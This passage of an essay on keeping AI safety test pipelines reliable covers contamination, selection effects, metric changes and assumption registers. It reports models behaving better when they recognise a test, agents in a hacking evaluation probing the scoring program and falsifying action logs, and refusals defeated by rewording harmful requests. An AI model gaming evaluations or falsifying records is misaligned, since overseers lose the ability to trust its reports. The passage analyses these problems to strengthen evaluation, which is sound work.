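| The assistant exceeds its instructions during a long list of requests | None | Everything, since every test ends after ten messages | Before more customers get the feature |
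| The assistant gives dangerous advice to a distressed customer | None, since the company dropped the politeness score | Everything | 31 July |

An empty cell in the second column means that a hazard has no test. A test that appears in no row may no longer be needed, or it may cover a hazard that somebody forgot to list.

A check listed in the table may still miss the risk it is meant to cover, so for each one, someone should describe a realistic case that it would catch and then try it. TD Bank, for example, could have written "two scenarios" next to Zelle. To test them, someone would have had to invent a launderer who sent more than $9,000 in five days, and might have noticed how unlikely that was.

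Anthropic's September card includes a table of this kind for chemical and biological weapons. It sorts the tests by whether they concern known weapons, novel ones or both, and lists the question each test should answer. Anthropic says it increasingly doubts whether the scores on one automated test in the table are a meaningful guide to real success, and that it intends to drop the test.

The company can also estimate how much of the assistant's use falls outside the table. Suppose engineers draw 200 recent conversations at random and find that 60 involve something that no test resembles. The estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 36%. Most of those conversations may be harmless, so the figure doesn't measure danger. But if it was 10% in January, the suite now covers a smaller share of the assistant's use, and engineers can start with the 60 conversations when deciding what to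 examine.

### Expiry dates and triggers for review

Each test should have an expiry date, after which its result turns grey on the dashboard even if the test passes. To renew it, somebody has to confirm that the hazard still exists, that the test still resembles real use, and that the scores can still change the decision. If the company has 40 tests that each expire after six months, it would do 80 renewals a year, or about three every two weeks. Tests of fast-changing features need to expire sooner.

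Renewal can become a formality for the same reasons that people stop reading transcripts. One defence is to require fresh evidence each time, such as five recent conversations set beside five test prompts. If the reviewer can easily tell which are which, the test needs revising. A model may also be able to tell them apart and behave better when it recognises a test.

A saturated refusal test can stay in the suite to catch sudden declines, as long as nobody treats it as evidence about rare failures. A saturated test of a dangerous ability should show "not ruled out" until the company has a harder one. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in a range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. That describes the evidence fairly, but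 an inconclusive result does not rule out the danger when the company decides whether to release the model.

Expiry dates deal with slow change. Faster changes call for an immediate review of the affected rows, and the company should decide in advance which ones count:

- The assistant gains a tool, a permission or a new underlying model.
- It becomes available to a new group of customers or in a new language.
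- Its use grows tenfold, or the share of conversations that no test resembles rises by ten percentage points.
- A monitor raises no alerts for a month when it normally raises several.
- The company or a competitor has an incident that the current tests would have missed.

After an incident, engineers should write a test that reproduces it and run that test on the version that misbehaved. If that version passes, the test hasn't captured the fault. They should then vary the wording, language and length of the task so that the test covers more than one conversation. OpenAI found that when its long-running model improved on tests built from incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. These tests cover only failures that somebody noticed, so they cannot replace the search for hazards that have not yet caused a failure.

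At TD Bank, employees had identified the gaps but managers kept postponing the work, so a table and a list of triggers would not have been enough. A company therefore needs a default for hazards without a test, so that postponing the test has a visible consequence. For instance, a feature with an untested hazard might stay limited to 1% of customers, with people reading a sample of its conversations, until a test exists or a named manager accepts the risk in writing for a fixed period.

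### Keeping results comparable over time

Engineers may object that they can't tell whether the system is getting safer if the test suite keeps changing. If the company replaces ten tests and the pass rate falls from 97% to 88%, the assistant may have become worse, or the new tests may be harder.

The objection has some force, since even a technical update to a test can make scores harder to compare. Anthropic updated a test of virology knowledge to work with newer models' settings. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful, and it may be right. But someone who compared a score on the old version with one on the new could easily have seen a trend that did not exist.

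The company can avoid most of this problem by dividing the suite into a fixed core and a rotating part. It might keep 24 of the 34 tests unchanged for a year and replace some of the other ten every quarter. The core shows whether the assistant still does what it used to do, and the rotating part covers new hazards and recent incidents. The dashboard should show the two results separately, because a combined figure would bring back the original problem.

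The company also needs to run each new test on the previous version of the assistant. Suppose the previous version failed only one of the tests used last quarter, and the current version fails four of this quarter's ten rotating tests. If the previous version fails the same four, the tests became harder and the assistant probably did not get worse. If it fails only one of them, the assistant probably did get worse. Running ten tests on the previous version takes little work, but the company has to keep that version in working order.

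Anthropic uses a more elaborate form of this method for a capability index that combines many benchmarks. The index uses item response theory to estimate the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, so results from models tested on both an old test and a new one link the two. Anthropic recalculates every model's score each time the set of tests changes, so the published scores shift slightly between reports, though by less than the margin of error. Scores from the same calculation are therefore better for showing a trend.

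Even a fixed core becomes less useful over time. Engineers get to know its prompts, models may saturate it, and customers' habits drift from what it tests. At the end of the year, the company should review the core like any other part of the suite and run the old and new cores side by side for one release. Changing the core will make long-term comparisons somewhat less precise. TD Bank kept its scenarios almost unchanged for eight years, which would have made its alerts easy to compare from year to year, but most of its customers' payments went unmonitored.

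## Finding out whether the system was tuned to the tests

A test that covers a current risk can still mislead people who have been using its results to guide their work. Suppose the invented company tests its assistant with 400 requests for dangerous advice, and 5% of the answers are harmful. Managers tell the engineers to bring the figure down, and a month later it is 3%. The assistant may have become safer, but the engineers could also have lowered the figure in other ways.

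The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too strong for most safety tests, which keep some value after people start working towards them. It also gives no hint of what went wrong. A score can improve without the system becoming safer in at least four ways:

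- Engineers train the system on the test's prompts, or on material very like them.
- Engineers build many versions and release the one with the best score.
- Someone changes the prompts, the grading or the threshold and leaves the system as it was.
- The system behaves better during tests than in use.

### Training on the test

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from programming tests. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI tracks this ability as part of its policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting the scores.

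One reason was contamination, which means that a model was trained on a test's questions or answers. The problems come from public code, which many developers use as training material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, over up to 15 turns, to draw out details. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact parts of the problem description for some tasks. Google's model could do this when given only a task's identification number.

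OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that had seemed almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests accepted only fixes that used a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later release of the software had introduced that setting.

The other reason was that many of the hidden tests were wrong. Experienced engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Most of the flawed tests either required details that a correct fix did not need or checked for features that the description never mentioned. These 82 tasks were about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest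 improvement.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Models could have passed those tasks without contamination, because some hidden tests were lax enough to accept an incomplete fix, and a model can sometimes guess what an overly strict test requires. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI did not recommend a replacement this time.

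A score higher than anyone could honestly get is a useful sign of tuning, because people can spot it without seeing the training data. A company can check for this deliberately by adding, say, ten questions whose "correct" answers are arbitrary, such as a made-up reference number that appears only in the answer key. An assistant that gets several right was almost certainly exposed to the key.

Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is on a test of a dangerous ability, which leads the developer to err on the side of caution, but it can also make an assistant look safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

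Refusal tests have a related weakness even when nobody has trained on the exact prompts. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests that researchers often use. Many of the requests use blunt, alarming language that a real wrongdoer would probably avoid, and many are near-copies of each other. Removing close duplicates reduced AdvBench from 520 requests to 207. When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming language but kept the harmful purpose, models that had refused most of the original requests complied with most of the new ones.

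Refusals therefore seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what it is for. Golchin and Wetter think that developers' training and internal tests probably rely on the same kind of wording, because models from many companies failed in the same way, but they did not see any company's training data. A language model graded the answers, so the exact failure rates may be somewhat inaccurate, but the change was far too large for ordinary grading errors to explain.

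The invented company can look for the same problem by writing new prompts that have the same purposes as the old ones but different wording. Suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to 4 of the 400 old prompts and 16 of 400 new ones. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new prompts might be harder, which engineers can check by giving both sets to another model whose developer has used neither for training. If that model does equally well on both, the assistant was probably tuned to the old prompts.

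Preventing contamination is mostly routine work. Test authors can put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in every file, so that engineers can search for it and remove those files from the training data. They can also put tests behind a password, as OpenAI suggests. If a company trains on its customers' conversations and runs its tests through the live assistant, the test prompts will end up in later training data unless somebody filters them out.

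### Choosing the best of many versions

A score can be misleading in a second way, even if the prompts and the training data were kept separate. Suppose the company builds 20 versions of the assistant, all of which truly give harmful answers 5% of the time, and tests each on 400 prompts. The average version will fail 20 times, but chance will make some look better than others. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4 failures. The lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, so the version that looks best will have about 12 failures, or 3%.

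So the company releases the "3%" version and believes it has removed two fifths of the harmful answers, while customers still get them 5% of the time. Testing more versions makes the illusion bigger, and using more prompts makes it smaller. The table shows the average score of the best version when every version truly fails 5% of the time:

| Versions tested | Best score on 400 prompts | Best score on 4,000 prompts |
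|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 4.2% |

These figures assume that the versions' failures are independent. Versions that differ only slightly tend to fail on the same prompts, so their scores vary less and luck contributes less to the best score.

A passing threshold gives little protection when many versions are tested, because each version is another chance to pass by luck. Rerunning a failed test makes a pass weaker evidence for the same reason. Suppose a version passes if it fails no more than 14 of 400 tests (3.5%). A version with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 10% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is about 88%.

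A result of 12 failures in 400 tests doesn't show whether the company tested one version or picked the best of 20, so engineers should log every test run, including those of abandoned versions. They can also retest the best-scoring version on new prompts. If its advantage came from luck, its score will fall back towards the average of all the versions tested.

The standard protection is a held-out test, which the company keeps from everyone who trains, tunes or selects the system. The chosen version's luck on the first 400 prompts does not carry over to 400 prompts that weren't used to choose it, so if its true failure rate is 5%, it should fail about 20 of them.

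This protection weakens as engineers reuse the held-out test. If the winner fails and they submit the runner-up, then the third-best version, they are selecting by the held-out score. With the same threshold of 14 failures, the chance that at least one of five unsafe versions passes is 41%. To allow five attempts and keep that chance below 5%, the company would need a threshold that each unsafe version has only a 1% chance of meeting, which is about 10 failures in 400. But a good version with a true failure rate of 2% would miss that stricter threshold nearly one time in five. Using more prompts would reduce both kinds of error.

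Engineers who see which held-out prompts failed can patch those answers and leave the underlying weakness alone. A separate person should run the test, report only a pass or a fail, and retire the prompts after a fixed number of uses. The retired prompts can join the ordinary suite, where engineers can study them. A bare "fail" will frustrate whoever has to fix the problem, so the person running the test might also name the general area of the failure, such as medical advice, and leave the engineers to find their own examples.

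### Changing the measure instead of the system

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers can pay their debts. The bank limited such positions partly through value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. For example, a one-day value at risk of $100 million at 95% confidence means losses should exceed $100 million on about one day in 20.

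The case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* says that the office exceeded its limit for four days in a row and switched to a new model on 30 January. Its risk immediately appeared to fall by half. The main public account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). According to an extract in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), the office adopted the model hurriedly while it was over its limit, and the bank did not get the required regulatory approval. The lower risk figure ended the breach and left room for substantially riskier trading. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

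The switch changed the estimate without any change in the positions. JPMorgan later found that it had implemented the new model badly, and went back to the old one. Its inquiry identified a spreadsheet that divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values, instead of by their average as the modeller had intended. If a rate moved from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet recorded a change of 2/10, or 20%, instead of 2/5, or 40%.

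Analysts had concluded that the old model overstated risk. They may have been sincere, and such complaints are sometimes right. But the office needed a lower number, so nobody there had much reason to look for mistakes in the new model that produced it. The timing should have prompted an independent check before the new figure counted towards the limit.

The invented company could face a smaller version of this. Suppose the account-access test fails with seven disclosures, and an engineer replaces the grading program with one that finds four in the same answers. The new program may be more accurate, but before relying on it, the company should run both programs on the last ten weeks of answers and have a person read every answer they grade differently. The old result should stand until somebody outside the release team has explained the difference.

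In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. The threshold concerns models that could help people develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and reaching it calls for wider protections. Under the old wording, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to obtain and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to substitute for scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it for the whole project when they would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

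Anthropic printed both versions of the threshold side by side in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 and called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It added that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* disputes that the change is a clarification. It calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and the change a weakening of the policy, because a model could give significant help without replacing a top specialist. Its author can see why someone might take the new position but thinks it sets the threshold too high. Anthropic (2026) writes on the policy's web page that the update "revises" the threshold to better track the threat.

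Anthropic's supporting argument does not show that the company relaxed nothing. If every model below the old threshold is also below the new one, the new threshold could be the same or higher. The company would need to argue the reverse, that any model which crossed the old threshold would also cross the new one. But calling the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross also goes too far. The old wording required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new wording includes damage comparable to it, so the new threshold is easier to cross in that respect.

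"Revision" is the more accurate word, but unlike in JPMorgan's case, there is little sign that Anthropic changed the threshold to let a model pass. It had assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which is generally more capable than Opus 4.8, under the old wording and had not found that it crossed the threshold. The comparison is not conclusive, because Opus 4.8 scored higher on two of the chemical and biological tests. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by stating whether each of its next few models crosses the old threshold as well as the new one.

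Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the new wording and revises another threshold, for automated AI research. It specifies that a steady or slowing pace of progress does not cross that threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

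Each revision may have a good reason, so it helps to look at several together. A company can log every change to its tests and thresholds and note whether it made passing easier or harder. If honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance that five in a row all made passing easier.

### Behaving differently during a test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure. The cars kept their nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limit during a test, but could emit up to 40 times the limit on the road.

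The Volkswagens would have passed the laboratory test however many times it was repeated. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models far exceeded the limit, while a car from another manufacturer mostly stayed within it. The third car showed that a diesel could do well under those conditions.

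Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently under test, but a language model could end up doing the same without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever scores well and tests often look unlike real use. The first step would be for the model to recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.8 to make the same kind of distinction, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus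 4.7. Without being asked, Opus 4.8 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26% of runs of one sabotage evaluation, but in about 1% of runs of another.

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tested this by suppressing patterns inside Opus 4.8 associated with recognising a test. The model became moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse, to deceive people unprompted and to leave out important information. This is suggestive, but suppressing one meaningless pattern as a control reduced the model's mentions of testing about as much as suppressing the real ones. That drop may therefore have come partly from the disturbance itself. Anthropic judged the effects on behaviour to be modest and the trend worth watching. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

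Counting how often a model mentions a test will probably understate how often it recognises one. In about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's training episodes, its written reasoning included speculation about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of the episodes it sampled. The two figures measure different things, because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to exploit it, but some of that awareness never appeared in the text.

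Tests can still expose a faulty model that recognises most of them. Suppose the model misbehaves in half of the tests it fails to recognise and in none of those it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, each test has a 10% chance of exposing the fault, and 20 tests together have an 88% chance, provided that recognising one test doesn't make the model more or less likely to recognise another. If all 20 share a recognisable feature, such as the same fictional company name, the model may recognise every one. Varying the names, formats and lengths of tests is therefore more useful than adding more tests of the same kind.

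Models can also target the scoring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack for METR and found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that it seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring program worked, and less at stealing answers. Many of the agents could not pass honestly because mistakes in the test made their tasks impossible. They also expected the scoring program to read the records of their actions, although OpenAI had not set it up to do so, and some experimented with falsifying those records. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small in the cases the investigators saw.

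A broken task gives a wrong measurement, and the impossible tasks suggest that it may also push a capable agent towards cheating. This is another reason to audit tests, as OpenAI did with its programming benchmarks. Companies should remove broken tasks and keep the scoring program out of the agents' reach. They should also compare each agent's record of its actions with one from a system the agent cannot alter.

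The invented company can check whether its assistant behaves differently when tested by reviewing real conversations, its equivalent of a road test. The account-access test found disclosures in 3 of 500 answers, or 0.6%. Suppose staff then read 1,000 real conversations in which customers tried to get into someone else's account and find 20 disclosures, or 2%. The gap is about 2.5 times its standard error. Either real customers ask in more effective ways than the test prompts do, or the assistant is more careful during tests.

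The company can separate these explanations by replacing the personal details in the 1,000 real conversations and replaying them in the test environment. If the assistant again discloses something in about 2% of them, the original test prompts were too easy. If the rate falls to about 0.6%, the assistant is probably reacting to something in the test environment. Engineers can then remove possible giveaways, such as invented account numbers or identical opening instructions, one at a time to see which removal brings the failures back.

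### When a better score is good news

Engineers could fairly object to this suspicion, because good tests are meant to help them improve the system. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in 5% of answers, someone should study those failures and fix them, and the score should then improve. OpenAI's long-running model became safer in use this way.

Choosing the version with the best test score can also make the system safer. In the example of the 20 versions, the 3% score was due to chance, because every version had the same true failure rate. Suppose instead that the true rates vary around the average of 5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The version with the best score will then score about 2.2% on average, and its true rate will be about 3.7%. The company is right to choose that version because it is safer than average, but it would be wrong to tell a customer or a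 regulator that the failure rate is 2.2%.

Engineers should be free to work towards a test, provided the company uses a different one to report the system's safety. The company could divide 8,000 prompts at random into a working set, which engineers can study as much as they like, and a held-out set, which they never see. Suppose that over six months the failure rate falls from 5% to 2% on the working set and from 5% to 3.5% on the held-out set. Half of the improvement has carried over to unseen prompts, and the company should report 3.5% in its safety case. If the held-out set had only 400 prompts, a fall from 5% to 3.5% could easily be luck, so the company would not yet know whether the system had improved on unseen prompts at all.

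## Finding the assumptions built into the pipeline

In January, the invented company set the disclosure threshold for its account-access test. The assistant could then read only customers' names and order numbers, so a manager chose 1% and an engineer typed the figure into the test script. In May, engineers gave the assistant access to addresses and phone numbers. A disclosure can now do much more harm, but the threshold is still 1%.

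The manager's reasoning was sound in January. But the script contains only the number, and the reason is in meeting notes. Engineers usually review code when somebody changes it, so an unchanged line rarely gets reviewed, even if the facts behind it change.

Other judgements become permanent in the same way. Suppose the company picked the customers for its one-day trial at random in January and has used the same list ever since. The trial never includes anyone who joined later. Each account in the test environment has one owner, although some real customers share an account with a relative. The grading program looks for addresses in the format that customers used when an engineer wrote the program.

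Sometimes people do revisit a threshold, but only to make it fit a change they have already made. In 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes how the plant had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool, probably to save money. The plant raised the threshold of its high-temperature alarm to match, so the alarm could no longer give early warning.

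### The 21st input at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that looks for signs of an attack on its customers' computers. One part of the software, the sensor, runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers a small file of new detection rules, and computers that loaded it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed more than 8.5 million machines, according to the technology news site The Stack. ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* reports that the outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and shops.

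CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs for a new type of rule, which engineers had added to the sensor in February. A definitions file listed 21 inputs for each rule of this type to examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as a rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, because a wildcard accepts any value and the sensor didn't need to read the missing input.

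One of the rules in the July file had a specific pattern in that field. The table shows how the mismatch got past each layer of protection, and what people had to take for granted to rely on that layer:

| Layer | Why it did not stop the mismatch | What people took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases | Every case had a wildcard in the 21st field | Future rules will resemble the test rules |
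| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule accepted any value in every field | A rule that matches everything also tests everything |
| Four live rules in March and April | None of them used the 21st input | A new rule will behave like the earlier ones |
| Validator, a program that checks each file before release | It compared the July file with the definitions, which said 21 | The sensor supplies what the definitions say |
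| Interpreter, the part of the sensor that reads the rules | It tried to read a 21st input without checking that one existed | The validator has already rejected any impossible rule |
| Release | The file went to all customers without a small trial | The earlier layers have caught anything serious |

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons why the company released the file: the testing in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of the earlier rules. None of these could have exposed the mismatch, because the tests and the earlier rules all used wildcards, and the validator used the same wrong number as the definitions file.

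CrowdStrike already released new sensor code in stages, starting with its own computers and then moving to early adopters. It did not do this for rule files, which it classed as configuration data and designed for a fast response to new threats, but reading a rule file could still crash a computer.

CrowdStrike then made a change at each layer. The tool that builds the sensor now counts the inputs, and the interpreter checks that an input exists before reading it. Automated tests now put a specific value in each field, and the company tests every new rule before releasing it in stages. The field tests alone would probably have caught the fault, because they would have crashed a test machine in February.

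The invented company would have a similar problem if the program that writes its test prompts and the program that grades the answers both used the same outdated list of types of personal data. If phone numbers were missing from the list, no prompt would ask for one, and the grading program would ignore any that the assistant disclosed.

### Assumptions that stop being true

CrowdStrike's engineers relied on an assumption that was false from the start. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, relied on one that had been true for years until an improvement elsewhere made it false.

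Every few minutes, a Cloudflare program builds a file that helps the company's network tell people from automated visitors. The program queries a database for a list of columns, and its programmers had assumed that the result would cover only one part of the database. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions to make it more secure and reliable. The same query then also returned columns from a second part, and the file more than doubled in size. The software that reads the file had a limit of 200 entries, which had seemed generous because the software was using only about 60. The larger file exceeded that limit and crashed the software, and many websites were unreachable for about three hours.

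Cloudflare decided to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as files from its users. An AI company could do the same with the files its own tools write, such as the list of prompts for each night's tests.

Staged releases, one of CrowdStrike's remedies, also rely on somebody in the trial using whatever has changed. Google released new code for its cloud service region by region, but the faulty part was "never exercised", according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. On 12 June 2025, a change of that kind, with some fields accidentally left blank, spread around the world within seconds and crashed the software everywhere. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said that a feature flag, a switch for turning on a feature gradually, would have exposed the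 fault before release.

The invented company can reduce this risk by recording how many customers in the one-day trial used the feature that changed. If none did, the trial provides no evidence about that feature.

### Practical drift

A crash revealed those faults, but practical drift, a gradual loss of safety margin in operation, can continue for years while nothing visibly goes wrong.

Denney and Pai illustrate this with the aircraft described earlier, which uses a camera to steer itself along the runway. One safeguard disengages the camera system if the aircraft strays too far from the centre line. Suppose the operator wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner and lets them stray further before the safeguard acts. More aircraft can now use the runway, and none veers off it. But the safety case's claim that the safeguard acts at the original distance is now false.

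The operator may loosen the emergency braking next, because performance has improved and nobody has been hurt. Denney and Pai stress that these are ordinary trade-offs, not attempts to evade safety rules. They compare such trade-offs to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit, which is generally riskier but not always unsafe.

Their method estimates the added risk before an accident reveals it. Like the rule for revising probabilities described earlier, it adds the counts from operation to those from testing. In their example, the safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. After the operator loosens it, it fails in four of ten operations, so the estimate falls to (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or about 71%. They also update the chance that the runway markings are obscured, one of the situations that call for the safeguard, from 10 in 200 (5%) to 14 in 210 (6.7%).

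When Denney and Pai put both figures into their risk model, the chance that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, which is 1.49 times the original. Both values fall in the same risk category, so a dashboard that displays only the category would not change. If the operator also loosens the emergency braking, the chance rises to about 24 per 100,000, which is 15 times the original and above the approved level. Even then, the operator would have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an aircraft running off the side of the runway.

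The pipeline must count failures by the original standard, even after the operator has relaxed it. Otherwise some failures will be recorded as successes, and the data won't show the drift. Suppose the invented company's assistant used to ask for two proofs of identity but now asks for one, because customers complained. If the account-access test counts a disclosure as a failure only when the assistant breaks the current identity rule, the change will make the test easier to pass. Customers will also be happier, so the dashboard will show improvement in both test results and customer satisfaction.

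Ten operations are too few to show that a safeguard has become worse. A safeguard that works 75% of the time has about a 22% chance of failing four or more times in ten operations. Denney and Pai set the alarm limit at two failures in ten, and the same safeguard has a 47% chance of exceeding it. They also suggest tracking the risk ratio over time and fitting a trend line, which should be more informative than a single batch.

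The example itself appears to rest on an unstated assumption that the safeguard succeeded in operations where it may not have been needed. Denney and Pai treat the markings as obscured in only four of the ten operations, but they count the other six as successes for the safeguard. Without those six, the estimate would be 24/36, or 67%, and the increase in risk would be larger.

### An assumption register

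Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposes monitoring the assumptions that a system's safety depends on. She adapts a method that the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army's long-term planning. For each assumption, engineers record how and when they will check it and what they will do if it is false.

She would include any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, because people often estimate likelihoods badly. For example, a battery problem on Boeing's 787 was expected once in 10 million flight hours but happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

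An assumption register for a safety pipeline can be a table with five columns. In July, three rows of the invented company's register might look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Indicator that would show it false | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% disclosure rate is tolerable because answers can reveal only names and order numbers | Head of privacy | List of the data the assistant could read in January | The assistant can read anything that is not on the list | 31 July, or when its permissions change |
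| Customers in the one-day trial resemble customers in general | Head of customer support | Random selection from all customers in January | The share of Spanish conversations in the trial differs from the overall share by more than five percentage points | 31 August, or when the company enters a new market |
| The grading program recognises disclosures as well as careful people do | An engineer outside the release team | In June it found all 40 disclosures in a set that two people had graded | It misses any disclosure in the 50 answers that a person regrades each month | 30 September, or when the format of answers changes |

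Filling in the first row shows that its assumption is false, because the assistant has been able to read addresses since May. The third row has better evidence, but a program that found all 40 disclosures could still miss about 7% of disclosures in general, at 95% confidence.

These indicators measure whether the checks themselves still make sense, unlike safety performance indicators, which are tied to claims about the system's safety. The company should decide in advance what happens when an indicator crosses its limit. For example, every check that depends on the assumption could turn grey until the owner reviews it.

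The triggers in the last column, which Leveson calls signposts, work like the ones for reviewing tests. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) points out that triggers chosen in advance do not account for changes in context, which is a good reason to set a review date as well.

To fill in the register, engineers can read each check's script and settings and ask what must be true for each number, list and expected format to be right. The register will be long but probably manageable. Leveson describes an analysis of one part of NASA's safety management that listed 250 potential risks, most of which did not need continual assessment. At the time, NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, none of which helped predict the loss of Columbia.

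A structured search can also find warning signs that experienced staff have missed. At a water treatment plant, researchers using a method related to Leveson's identified 43 warning signs, only six of which were already in use. The plant's managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system.

### How a register becomes paperwork

The safety case for the Nimrod military aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The review found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's description of the work as essentially a "tick-box" exercise.

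An assumption register could easily become a formality too. Owners might renew each row by changing the date and leaving last year's evidence in place. If no indicator crosses its limit for a year and the register never delays a release, the assumptions may all be true, or nobody may be checking them.

The company can test the indicators and their owners by making one of the assumptions false in a copy of the pipeline, as it would with a seeded fault. For example, an engineer might fill the trial list with English-speaking customers and see whether the indicator in the second row changes and whether the head of customer support acts on it. The company should also delete any row that could not affect a release decision, so that owners have time to check the rest properly.

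Even an accurate register is useless if nobody acts on it. Two years before the Bhopal accident, an audit found that many of the plant's safety devices were broken or inadequate, but Union Carbide did not make sure anyone repaired them. Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to be responsible for monitoring and acting, because project managers are under conflicting pressures. The release manager in the invented company therefore should not own the 1% threshold.

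### Searching for defeaters

A more serious weakness is that nobody may think to list the most dangerous assumptions. CrowdStrike's engineers would probably never have listed the assumption that the sensor supplies as many inputs as the definitions file specifies, because they had no reason to doubt it.

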